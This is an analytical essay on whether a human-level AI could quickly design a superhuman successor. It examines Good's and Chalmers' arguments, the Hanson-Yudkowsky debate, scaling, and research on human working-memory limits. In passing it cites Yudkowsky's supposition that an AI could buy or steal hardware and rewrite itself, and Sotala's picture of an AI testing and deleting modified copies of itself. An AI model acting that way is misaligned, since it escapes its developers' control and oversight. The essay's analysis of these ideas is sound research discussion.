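# Whether human-level AI could readily design superhuman AI

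## The claim and the terms it uses

The claim that human-level AI could readily design superhuman AI is one of the oldest arguments about where AI is heading. Suppose a company builds a system that does AI research about as well as a good human researcher. It can read the literature, propose a change to how models learn, write the code, run the experiment and judge the result. The company then asks this system to design a better one. People were clever enough to build the present system, so a machine as clever as those people ought to manage the next improvement. It may even have an edge, because the human brain limits human thought. The usual example is working memory, which holds the information a person is using at the moment. An engineer might give a machine a larger working memory, while people are limited to the one they were born with.

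"Readily" covers two questions. Could a human-level system produce such a successor at all? And could it do so quickly, in months, say, and not decades? A yes to the first leaves the second open. A research team can know exactly what it wants to build and still have to wait for the computers to finish, and the longest training runs for current models take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

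### Good's argument and its later name

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out the repetition that Good left implicit. One AI system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research.

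Good's starting point matters a great deal here. The machine in the 1965 argument is already far above any human being, and it is not very surprising that such a thing could out-design its human makers. A human-level machine starts lower down. Thousands of good AI researchers exist already, and AI advances at whatever pace they manage; a machine that merely equals one of them adds one more researcher to the pile. To get from there to a superhuman successor, the argument needs something extra, such as a great many copies, a great deal of speed, or the removal of some limit that holds the human researchers back. (The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied explicit premises for this lower rung of the ladder.)

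The process is now called recursive self-improvement, a term Ord traces to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2001. Writers use it in at least three senses. LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, defines it most narrowly in its wiki entry *Recursive Self-Improvement*, as improving one's own ability to make improvements. Human progress so far does not meet this definition, because each generation inherits more knowledge and better tools but works with the same brain. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, notes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that people often use the term for full automation, in which AI develops AI with no human intervention. Ord uses it for anything from people doing nearly all of the work to AI doing all of it, whether the gains soon die down or grow explosively.

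Ord's broad sense of "recursive self-improvement" is the useful one because it doesn't settle the question by definition. In this sense, the term means a process in which AI helps build better AI, which is in turn better at building AI. An intelligence explosion is the special case in which this process speeds up and carries AI far past human ability. By these definitions, recursive self-improvement has already begun, but an intelligence explosion has yet to be shown.

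### What counts as human level

Definitions of "human level" vary considerably. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), defines artificial general intelligence as AI that performs at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. To count as superintelligence in the report, a system must reliably beat a hypothetical group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The report limits these experts to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve, which would keep raising the human standard. In the extreme case, people could match any superintelligence by first building one and then asking it for the answer.

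Neither bar fits the claim very well. The median person cannot design a language model, so a machine of median ability would never get the process going. At the other end, a successor would be remarkable long before it could outdo an entire research field. So the claim needs two intermediate levels:

- Human-level AI does intellectual work, including AI research, about as well as a capable person.
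- Superhuman AI is more capable than the most capable people at such work, and not merely faster or more numerous.

Even with the definitions fixed, there is no single point at which a system reaches human level, because AI systems have a very uneven profile of abilities compared with people. Among the recent feats that Genewein and colleagues list is OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in a finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. This was a famous open problem that no human mathematician had solved. Another is the conversion of Bun, a program of some 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Yet Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers complete in hours or days. Debugging research code is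 much closer to the daily work of building a successor than solving a famous problem about fluids is.

Security testing shows the same unevenness. The AI Security Institute, quoted in ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* (2026), found that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily finish others that people find hard.

A machine that matches a good researcher at every skill without exceeding them at any will probably never exist. By the time a system has caught up on its weakest research skill, it will be far ahead on others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level system to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. That supports the claim, since the machine could use those strengths to design superhuman AI. But it also means that impressive results in mathematics or programming are weaker evidence than they seem that a machine can do AI research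 from beginning to end. Research involves many different tasks, and a system that is brilliant at most of them may still need a person for the rest.

### Faster, more numerous, or better

A machine could surpass human researchers by thinking faster, by running as many copies of itself, or by thinking better. People arguing about superhuman AI often switch between these three claims, although each requires different evidence.

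Speed is the easiest to picture. Current language models can read several books in seconds, and using faster chips or more of them can speed up their internal processing too. A system that thought a hundred times faster than a person, but was otherwise the same, would do a century of thinking in a year.

Copying is the advantage with no human parallel. Training a human researcher takes decades and yields one researcher. The owner of a trained AI system can duplicate it exactly, including whatever it has learned, and run as many copies as the available computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that the computing power now available to a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas the leading companies today employ thousands. The estimate depends on the large assumption that AI systems would reach expert level at AI research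 while costing about as much to run as today's models.

Thinking better is harder to define. It means having ideas or following arguments that the best people, working at ordinary speed and in ordinary numbers, could not. For example, a mind with enough working memory to hold fifty interacting parts of a problem at once might see a solution that someone who can hold only a few would miss. Genewein and colleagues list a larger working memory among the advantages of digital minds, alongside speed and copying, though listing an advantage doesn't show how large it is.

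Genewein and colleagues give reasons for and against the idea that quantity can substitute for quality in intelligence. If intelligence is fundamentally a search through possibilities, then more computing power means more search and so more intelligence. But they point out that brute-force search fails on virtually every problem of realistic size, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from searching more cleverly. Still, they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would together amount to superintelligence.

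That may well be right about the effect on the world. A company with a million tireless researchers would be formidable even if none of them was a genius. But the claim about a superhuman successor is a different one, and conflating the two makes it look better supported than it is. Ord makes a similar complaint about recent mathematical models of the feedback loop. Many of them track how efficiently AI runs, so they describe an explosion in the supply of labour and leave out intelligence itself. Speed and numbers matter to the claim about a successor mainly because a large, fast workforce of human-level systems might discover how to build something that thinks better, though it also might not.

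### Making a model and designing its successor

I. J. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. The field took a different approach. Developers don't write a modern language model's abilities into it by hand, and they only partly understand how it works.

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the longest-established stage of training, a computer feeds the network text from an enormous collection, mostly written by people. The network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), the computer measures how wrong the prediction was, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The computer repeats this over trillions of tokens. Predicting text well requires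 a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning, which the network learns in the process.

Further stages shape the network into a useful assistant or researcher. The most important here is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem, a checker scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works best where checking is quick and reliable. According to Genewein and colleagues, over the past year these later stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. Finally, the developer freezes the parameters and deploys the model, which can use more computing power on a hard question by reasoning at length before it answers.

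All of this takes computing power on a vast scale, and the useful amount of it has been growing for three separate reasons. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each dollar buys about 1.5 times more computing every year, that spending on hardware rises about 2.5 times, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Multiplied together these give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

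which they round down to tenfold growth a year in "effective compute". Each factor is uncertain, so the product is more uncertain still. But the breakdown shows where an AI researcher could make a difference soonest. Better algorithms are software, and a developer can put a software improvement to use almost at once, whereas better chips have to wait for factories.

"Designing a successor" now has a fairly definite meaning. It involves choosing the network's structure and training algorithm, assembling or generating the data, inventing reinforcement learning tasks and ways to check the answers, testing ideas on small models, guessing which results will hold at full size, and then starting the full training run and fixing what goes wrong. The successor is the resulting network, either entirely new or the old one with further training, together with the software around it. Ord's "generation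 time" is the time it takes to go from an AI system to a successor that can repeat this process.

This picture makes the claim more plausible in one way, because an AI system would not need to understand its own mind to build a better one, any more than its human makers did. But it also makes the claim less plausible, because the system could not enlarge its working memory directly, contrary to what the simple version of the argument tends to suggest. It would have to find a network design or a training method that produced a larger working memory and, harder still, a model that made good use of it.

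### What a system can improve

An AI system working on its successor can improve designs and code, training data, or the way many AI agents work together. Genewein and colleagues distinguish these three kinds of improvement and compare each with a way human abilities have grown.

An AI system's design and code are like its genes. They determine how capable the system could become with ideal data and enough computing power, and how efficiently it gets there. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes and tests programs, has found faster ways to multiply matrices, the arithmetic operation that neural networks perform most. Human genes change too slowly for genetic change to have mattered much in recent history, whereas an AI system's code can change in an afternoon. This is one reason to be careful about using human history to predict AI progress.

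Data has a role in AI development like that of culture in human progress. It includes anything a system produces that saves later effort, such as a proof, a software tool or a well-reasoned answer on which the next model can train. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and learning from the games, while its basic design stayed the same. So a system can go well past human level without anyone redesigning it, at least in a game where the rules determine who has won, but results in AI research are rarely so easy to judge.

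The organisation of agents corresponds to the division of labour. Even with a good library, Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to farm for a living. Specialised agents might likewise free up resources that a developer could use for more agents and finer specialisation. For now this is the most speculative of the three. Genewein and colleagues observe that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, with the same general model given different instructions, and that the gains often come just from working in parallel.

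### The steps the claim depends on

For a human-level system to produce a superhuman successor at all, on the argument from human limits, the following would have to be true.

1. The method that produced the human-level system can go further. If engineers had reached human level by copying a brain in fine detail, say, then equal skill at the same method might yield only another equal.
2. A limit such as working memory really does hold human thinking back, so that lifting it would produce a much better thinker.
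3. People do not already get round most of that limit by grouping items into familiar units, by practice, or by writing things down.
4. People who are stuck on a hard problem are short of room to think, and not of a fresh way of looking at it, which a break will sometimes supply.
5. AI systems with a longer working memory do in fact solve harder problems.
6. AI can do the work of design, including the choice of what to try and the judgement of what the results mean.

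Steps 2 to 5 concern one supposed advantage. If any of them fails, the argument is weaker, but the conclusion could still be true because a successor might surpass people for some other reason. Two more things affect whether the successor arrives quickly and whether others follow it at an increasing pace.

7. Each improvement makes the next one easier, or at least improves the designers faster than the remaining problems get harder.
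8. Computing power, data and the time that experiments take do not hold the whole process to roughly its present speed.

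## The argument that a human-level machine can be extended

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, considered whether engineers who built a human-level machine could extend their method to build a more capable one. He broke Good's argument into three premises, so that a critic has to say which one is wrong.

- Equivalence: before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
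- Extension: soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- Amplification: soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", by which Chalmers means disasters, a lack of interest in building such systems, or deliberate prevention. The premises therefore describe what designers could do if they wanted to and nothing prevented them. Chalmers also does not count extra speed alone as extra intelligence, so a human-level system on a faster chip does not satisfy the extension premise.

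The timescales are loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. Chalmers thought "within years" would not be an unreasonable reading of "soon after", but the argument doesn't rely on it. Someone could accept all three premises and still expect twenty years to pass between the first human-level system and the first superhuman one, which few people would describe as designing it readily.

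Chalmers gives two arguments for equivalence. The brain appears to be a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to reproduce what it does. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do so faster. For the later rounds of the loop, amplification rests on the proportionality thesis, which assumes that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design it. The first round, from a human-level machine to a superhuman successor, depends on the extension premise.

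### The extension premise line by line

Chalmers begins by observing that new computing products soon go out of date because somebody makes a better one, and he sees no obvious reason for AI to be different. His argument has three steps and a conclusion.

1. If there is human-level AI, an extendible method will have produced it.
2. If an extendible method produces it, we will soon have the capacity to extend that method.
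3. Extending the method will yield AI of greater than human level.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI of greater than human level will soon follow human-level AI.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Chalmers says that steps 2 and 3 follow immediately from this definition, so only step 1 needs defending.

That inference seems a little too quick, because a method that yields somewhat more intelligent systems might still not yield one that beats the most intelligent person alive. Chalmers starts from average human intelligence, which is far below that of the best researcher in the world. One easy improvement might cover a tenth of the distance, and the next might be much harder to find. The gap is smaller, but still there, if the first machine already does research as well as a capable researcher. So step 1 has to mean that the method leaves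 room for a lot of easy improvement beyond human level, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute. The argument is still useful because it directs attention to the particular method that gets AI to human level.

The "we" in step 2 refers to the human engineers who extend the method, so the premise could be true even if no AI system ever did any research. Applying it to AI designers requires the further premise that a machine as good as those engineers at their job could do what they can do. This seems safe enough if the machine is as good as they are at every part of the job and has the same computers, data and colleagues.

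Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that does not assume intelligence is a single quantity. It requires one ability that lets systems with more of it build systems with still more (his example is programming), and a second ability that people care about and that increases with the first. This version is probably better, given how uneven current AI systems are. But a successor could still be far better at programming and barely better at choosing which research questions to pursue. Chalmers calls the strength of such correlations a substantive open question.

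### Methods that might stop at human level

Biological reproduction is the only method known to produce human-level intelligence, and it is not obviously extendible. Chalmers remarks that parents can get better at the process, but "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses". Genetic engineering might change that, but the extendible method would then be genetic engineering rather than reproduction itself.

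Brain emulation is a more serious counterexample. It involves scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer in enough detail to reproduce its owner's behavior. Better scanning makes the simulation more faithful, but even a perfect emulation of an ordinary brain would only think like an ordinary person.

Chalmers answers that a method that isn't extendible could still help people find one that is. Emulated researchers could run on faster hardware or in large groups, engineers could try altering the emulations, and neuroscientists would learn a great deal from a brain they can pause and inspect. So step 1 needs only the weaker claim that either an extendible method produces human-level AI, or some other method does and soon leads to an extendible one.

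Chalmers gives direct programming, artificial evolution and machine learning as examples of methods that can probably be extended. With machine learning, engineers could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. This example has held up well. Language models are built with machine learning, and developers have made them more capable for years in both of these ways.

Pretraining raises a complication that was less pressing in 2010. It loosely resembles brain emulation because its target is human output, and a perfect score would mean perfect prediction of what people write. That wouldn't necessarily limit the network to the level of one person, since the text comes from millions of people who know different things. Still, it is a reason to wonder whether pretraining stops producing improvements somewhere around the level of the best human work.

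Reinforcement learning instead rewards a system for getting the right result. A proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it, and a program passes its tests or fails them. AlphaZero and the Navier–Stokes proof both went beyond what people had managed, which is good evidence that the present method extends past human level where a computer can check the answer. The evidence is much weaker for the parts of AI research where a person has to judge the work. Genewein and colleagues consider this evaluation problem one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement, because the process might stall or degenerate without feedback that improves as fast as the systems do.

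### Whether people are close to a limit

A critic of step 1 could also argue that the obstacle is intelligence itself rather than any particular method. Chalmers considers several versions of this objection. Humans might be about as intelligent as anything can be. They might be at a local maximum, where better minds are possible but can't easily be reached from minds like ours. Or better minds might be possible, but human designers might happen to be able to build only their equals.

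The reply to the idea that human intelligence is near the maximum is that this would be a strange coincidence. Human intelligence evolved recently, so evolution would have had to reach the ceiling just now. Eliezer Yudkowsky took this further in an exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. He argued that if a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to produce a technological civilisation, creatures at that lower level would be the ones having the conversation. On this view, people are close to the *minimum* intelligence needed to build computers, which is a poor reason to expect them to be close to the maximum possible. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange and a later public debate.

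Genewein and colleagues describe a formal measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages how well an agent does across every task a computer could in principle specify, with simpler tasks counting for more. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, updates the probability of each as evidence comes in, and picks the actions with the best expected long-run reward. No real computer can run AIXI, but some programs approximate it and are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. However, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains. These results suggest there is plenty of room above human level, but they don't show how to get there with a practical amount of computing power.

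The local maximum is harder to rule out. A process that improves a design through small changes, keeping only those that help, can reach a point where every small change makes the design worse, even though a much better one exists. Chalmers replies that a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways, so it is unlikely that none of them leads to improvement. He adds that a designer, unlike evolution, can spot a promising design quite different from the current one and go straight to it.

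Genewein and colleagues attribute the long improvement in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes that add up, with only a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network structure behind today's language models. This pattern suits a large number of AI systems running continuously quite well, because they can try small changes by the thousand. It gives less support to the idea that a single clever machine would work out the next design just by thinking about it.

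The remaining possibility is that human designers can build a machine as capable as themselves but no more capable. Chalmers finds this implausible, and it is implausible as a general law about designers. But if the method reached human level by learning from human work, there would be a reason for progress to slow at that point.

### Removing human limits

The other route to a superhuman successor starts from the human-level machine itself instead of the method used to build it. A digital mind need not have the limits of a biological one, so an engineer could remove those limits from a human-level system. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) surveys the possible advantages. The last column below follows Sotala's discussion of which advantages depend on hardware and which depend on minds being easy to understand and modify.

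| Advantage | What the machine could do | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed | Think the same thoughts in less time | Faster hardware |
| Parallel power and memory | Take more into account at once | More hardware, and a design that can use it |
| Editable algorithms | Swap a slow or wasteful procedure for a better one | New design |
| New mental modules | Process a kind of information that the human brain handles badly | New design, helped by more hardware |
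| Editable motivation | Work without boredom or fatigue | New design, or restarting from a rested copy |
| Copying | Run many instances of one trained mind | More hardware |
| Cooperation and shared skills | Work without rivalry and pass on an ability directly | New design, though identical copies make it easier |
| Freedom from human biases | Avoid errors such as overconfidence | New design, helped by more hardware |

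Speed is simple arithmetic. A mind that runs 10 per cent faster than another gains more than a month of thinking time every year. Parallel hardware is trickier, because some steps have to wait for others to finish. Sotala cites Amdahl's law: if a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 95 per cent of a task can run in parallel, 1,000 processors give a speed-up of 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or slightly under 20, so nearly all of the extra hardware is wasted. In practice, people often use parallel hardware to solve bigger problems rather than to finish the same one sooner. Sotala suggests that for a mind, this might be like having a larger working memory, with more trains of thought going at once.

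Better algorithms can matter even more than better hardware. One of Sotala's examples is a standard production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster machines account for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. The new mental modules are the most speculative entry. People have brain areas specialised for vision, and Sotala borrows Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", with which an AI would perceive the structure of a computer program as directly as people perceive the colour of an object.

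Two rows of the table, speed and copying, need only hardware. These advantages make a system faster or more numerous without making it superhuman. Nearly all the entries that would make it a better thinker need new design. The machine therefore has to solve a design problem to remove the limits whose removal was supposed to make it good at design. This doesn't defeat the argument, since the first limit might be easy to remove. But the claim that a machine need not share our limits implies only that somebody could remove them, not that a machine with human abilities would know how.

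Memory is hard to assign to either group. More of it is easy to buy, but Sotala lists improved parallel power among the advantages that depend on minds being modifiable.

### One more researcher

Suppose a company employs 2,000 AI researchers and its new human-level system does the work of one of them. The system raises the company's research capacity by 0.05 per cent. If 2,000 researchers would take a year to produce the next model, 2,001 would finish about four hours sooner, even if research could be divided perfectly among them, which it can't. A human-level system may well be able to help design a superhuman successor, but at this scale its contribution hardly matters.

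The obvious response is to run more copies. If the available computers can support millions of expert-level systems, as Chan and colleagues estimate for a leading developer, the 2,000 human researchers would soon be a small minority. In the discussion of *rebooting the singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that a thousand copies of one researcher are worth roughly as much as a thousand different people. The copies start out with the same ideas and training, but engineers can retrain and come up with new ideas, and a human-level system should be flexible enough to do the same. Copies also stay equally good as their number grows, whereas a company that keeps hiring from a fixed pool of talent ends up with weaker and weaker recruits.

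This argument is persuasive about talent but less so about variety. Genewein and colleagues note that human groups benefit both from working in parallel and from having members who differ, and they consider it an open question how far a group of near-identical language models can get the second benefit. Every copy starts with the same blind spots as the original.

In the debates that Hanson and Yudkowsky published, Yudkowsky defended the possibility that a small team might build an AI in a basement that then improves itself until it overtakes everyone else. Hanson replied that innovation consists mostly of many small gains, spread across a large community whose members borrow from one another. For example, a programming language with many users tends to improve faster than one with few. Hanson argued that an AI working alone, without such a community to borrow from, would need some other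 huge advantage to make up for it.

Hanson's historical example is the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who understood as early as 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and led a team with that aim. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. If better tools for making tools were enough to start a runaway process, Engelbart's team was well placed to start one. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Its tools did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson explains that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as the few big ones.

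Yudkowsky replied that computer chips run at billions of cycles a second, compared with about two hundred for neurons. At a millionfold speed-up, a subjective year of thought would take about 31 seconds. He added that an AI could read and rewrite every part of itself, run controlled experiments on its own thinking, and buy or steal more hardware. He also argued that adding more minds is a poor substitute for having a better one. Doubling the number of researchers does not double scientific output, and four chimpanzees cannot compete with one human, although a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

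The last of these supports one way of extending a human-level machine but weakens the case for another. If doubling the number of researchers doesn't double scientific output, a million copies of a human-level system will do much less than a million times the work of one. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees supports making a single mind larger or better, but not running many minds at the old level.

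Yudkowsky said that merely correcting the visible flaws in human thinking would take a mind past human level. He put the gain from avoiding red herrings, silly ideas and trips to the bathroom at a factor of a thousand on the thinking part of science. In what may be the most telling reply of the exchange, Hanson answered that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't mean you have any idea how to make a car. That seems right, because recognizing a limit is a different skill from knowing how to build a mind without it. People who argue from human limits often move from the first to the second without comment.

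Still, Hanson was mainly disputing whether one small project could outpace the rest of the world. He granted that machines vastly more powerful than human brains are possible, and thought it quite likely that smart machines would speed up economic growth. The basement scenario also doesn't look much like the way AI developed. Language models start out with a large share of what people have written down, and a human-level one would probably belong to a company with thousands of researchers and an enormous budget, so it would have the community that Hanson said it needed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, concludes that Hanson did slightly better than Yudkowsky on their side predictions, but those don't settle what happens once machines can do the research.

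### Understanding one's own design

According to Sotala, a mind can modify itself only if it understands its own architecture well enough to tell which changes are sensible. An AI might have an advantage here, since its makers could build it to be easy to modify and let it read its own design documents. This is plausible for an AI that people write by hand, but only partly true of a trained network.

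The program that defines the network and trains it is ordinary code, and a capable AI system can read it as well as a human engineer can. But what the network has learned is stored in its parameters, which nobody chose individually. A system could print out all of them and still understand little about how the network works, much as a complete list of the connections in a person's brain wouldn't explain how that person plays chess.

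So Yudkowsky's AI with full access to itself has less of an advantage than it seems to. Knowing which parameter to change, and what else the change will affect, is harder than making the change. Anyone studying a digital mind also has this access, including the system's human colleagues, who can copy the network, alter the copy and measure what happens. Hanson and Yudkowsky did at least agree that being unable to understand your own software is a drawback.

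How serious this drawback is depends on how much understanding the job needs. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is at one extreme because it rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Genewein and colleagues point out that this requires complete self-knowledge and runs into the limits that Gödel's theorems place on proof. No human-level system built from a trained network would come close to that standard. Plain trial and error is at the other extreme. Sotala describes a mind that makes thousands or even millions of modified copies of itself, tests them intensively over a long period and deletes the ones that are no better. This takes very little insight, though the tests could miss a harmful change that shows up only slowly.

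AI research today combines some theory with many rules of thumb and a great deal of testing. A human-level AI could work the same way without fully understanding itself, but it would need more experiments. Someone who understood why a network fails at a certain kind of problem might fix it at the first attempt, while someone who didn't would have to try fifty changes and train a model to test each. Lack of self-understanding is therefore a weak reason to doubt that a successor is possible, but a much better reason to doubt that it will arrive quickly.

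Sotala connects this with a deeper uncertainty, the "intelligibility of intelligence". General intelligence might be explained by a compact theory, as gravity is by relativity, or it might be a collection of special tricks. If it is a collection of tricks, improvement would probably be slow, because each trick would need its own work. In 2011 Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more major insights would be enough to build a mind, while Hanson thought most of a mind's power came from the quantity of useful things it knows. Language models give some support to both views, since the method for training one is fairly compact and the result is an enormous, untidy store of knowledge and skills.

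### Superhuman AI without an AI designer

Developers have one way of extending the method that requires very little new design: they do the same thing on a larger scale. Genewein and colleagues treat scaling as its own route to superintelligence, separate from self-improvement. In current systems, performance often follows an approximate power law, a formula of the kind

*E* = *k* / *C*^*a*

where *E* is the model's error, *C* is the computing power that went into training it, and *k* and *a* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Suppose, purely for illustration, that *a* is 0.05. Every tenfold increase in computing then cuts the remaining error by about 11 per cent. Nobody has to discover anything between one model and the next. They need ten times the computing, and enough data to go with it.

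Scaling takes some skill. Genewein and colleagues mention Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that outperformed larger ones because its developers trained it on more data for its size. Lower prediction error is also not the same as better research. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether scaling could take AI from human level to superintelligence or whether that would require a fundamentally new approach. They also report fairly broad agreement that current methods need additions to reach human level, including the ability to keep learning after training. If one of those additions gets AI to human level, the argument depends on whether that addition can be extended, which no one can test yet.

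But if scaling does keep working, a company could train a human-level system in one year and a superhuman one two years later, using a bigger data centre and much the same design. The extension premise would then be true, but the human-level system might have contributed nothing to its successor. So the arrival of superhuman AI would not be enough to show that human-level AI can design it. Showing that would require comparing the successor with what the human staff would have built without the system's help, in the same time and with the same computers.

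The easier the method is to extend, the less difference an AI designer makes, because people could extend it without one, so the AI would mainly save time. If the method is hard to extend, a good designer matters far more, but a machine only as capable as its makers will have about as much trouble as they do. Running many fast copies might eventually solve the problem. Otherwise, the machine has to be better than its makers at something that matters for the work, and the usual suggestion is that it could consider more information at once.

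## The limit on human working memory and what lifting it would change

Working memory is the usual example of a cognitive bottleneck, a single limit that holds back a mind's performance on many tasks. It is a sensible example because its capacity is small and measurable, and people who score well on tests of it tend to reason well too. But the measured capacity depends a good deal on the test, and it is much harder to show that extra working memory would improve someone's reasoning than to show that the two are correlated.

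### How many items people can hold

In the simplest test, an experimenter reads a list aloud at one item per second, and the participant repeats it. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reported that people can repeat about nine binary digits (zeros and ones), about seven decimal digits, or about five one-syllable English words.

These spans vary little, even though a word carries much more information than a digit. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23, while a word from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. If memory had a fixed capacity in bits, people would manage only two or three words. They manage five, so memory seems to hold a roughly fixed number of items, regardless of how much information each contains. Miller called these items chunks, meaning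 groups of smaller items that long-term memory lets a person treat as one, as when someone remembers a word without memorising its letters.

Miller also found that people can reliably tell apart only about six pitches, or five levels of loudness, when they hear the tones one at a time. He called it a fundamental mistake to attribute these results and the memory limit of about seven to a single limit on the whole mind, because the limit on judging tones is measured in bits and the limit on memory in chunks. The similar numbers are a coincidence. This makes it somewhat less likely that one upgrade would lift all the human limits at once.

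Psychologists then did little work on the exact size of the store for about forty years, as Cowan (2015) remarked in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect*. Most now use a figure lower than seven. Cowan (2001) argued in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and that the real limit is three to five chunks. People do better than this on ordinary lists partly because they can silently rehearse about two seconds' worth of speech. In a running-span test, the list stops without warning, which makes rehearsal much harder, and people recall only the last three to five digits.

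Tests of visual memory give similar results. According to *Why is it so hard to remember just a few objects*, most people do very poorly when they look at eight coloured circles, wait one second and then try to reproduce the colour of one. The psychologist Jeff Rouder, quoted by Medical Xpress (2008), compares working memory to three or four computer registers that each hold one object.

Not everyone accepts these fixed slots. Bays and Husain reported perfect performance with a large number of very simple items, which would be impossible with only four slots. Thiele, Pratte and Rouder (2011) replied that the test display had revealed the answer. Their own 18 participants scored perfectly on eight items when given the same clue, and people did worse without it. Rensink, in *Four-sight in Hindsight*, adds that the number changes even within one kind of experiment. People seem to hold about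 four items when they have to notice that something has changed, but only about one when they have to be sure that nothing has. Four is therefore a fair summary of many experiments, but nobody has found a mechanism in the brain that fixes the limit at four.

### How many variables people can relate

The number of digits a person can repeat is less relevant to designing a neural network than the number of factors they can consider together when the effect of each depends on the others. Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* with 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science. Each problem showed bar charts of fictitious results on an everyday topic, and the participant had to complete a verbal description to match the charts. All the participants had experience with this kind of data.

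One topic was cakes. Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake. This is a two-way interaction. If the difference between chocolate and carrot also depends on whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way. Every variable had two values, so each new variable doubled the number of bars, from 8 for a three-way interaction to 16 for a four-way and 32 for a five-way. Splitting the problem up doesn't help much, because the right description depends on all the variables together.

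Harder problems also involve more reading, which could have skewed the results. Halford and colleagues therefore compared a three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that together had the same number of bars, and they kept the amount of text as equal as they could.

In a study by Halford and colleagues, people's accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions among variables, and at five-way they did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), an account of the study, quotes participants saying things like "I kept losing information" about the harder problems. Halford and colleagues concluded that a person can process at most about four variables at once.

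The charts stayed in view the whole time, so nobody had to remember them. In the LessWrong post *What experiments would demonstrate "upper limits of augmented working memory?"*, Raemon (2019) takes the difficulty to be a limit on how many relationships a person can grasp at once. Raemon's example is a diagram of what makes a team of remote workers productive. Any small part of it made sense, but Raemon couldn't explain the whole diagram even while looking at it.

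This experiment is probably the best evidence for the second step of the argument, that such a limit holds human thinking back. In an announcement from the University of Queensland (2005), the researchers warned that an overloaded worker may fall back on a simplified version of the task and so make the wrong decision. An engineer whose system has ten interacting parts presumably does something similar. But the study had only 30 participants, and Halford and colleagues deliberately chose unfamiliar problems that block people's usual shortcuts. It therefore measures what people can do without shortcuts that are usually available to them at work.

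### How closely working memory tracks intelligence

Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems that do not depend on learned knowledge. Psychologists often measure it with matrix tests, in which a person picks the missing piece of a grid of patterns. In 1990 Kyllonen and Christal compared reasoning with working memory in four samples and found correlations between 0.80 and 0.90. Their paper's title states their conclusion that reasoning ability is little more than working-memory capacity. Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues (2023), in *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity*, object that the reasoning and working-memory tests both included arithmetic, so people who were good with numbers had an advantage in both.

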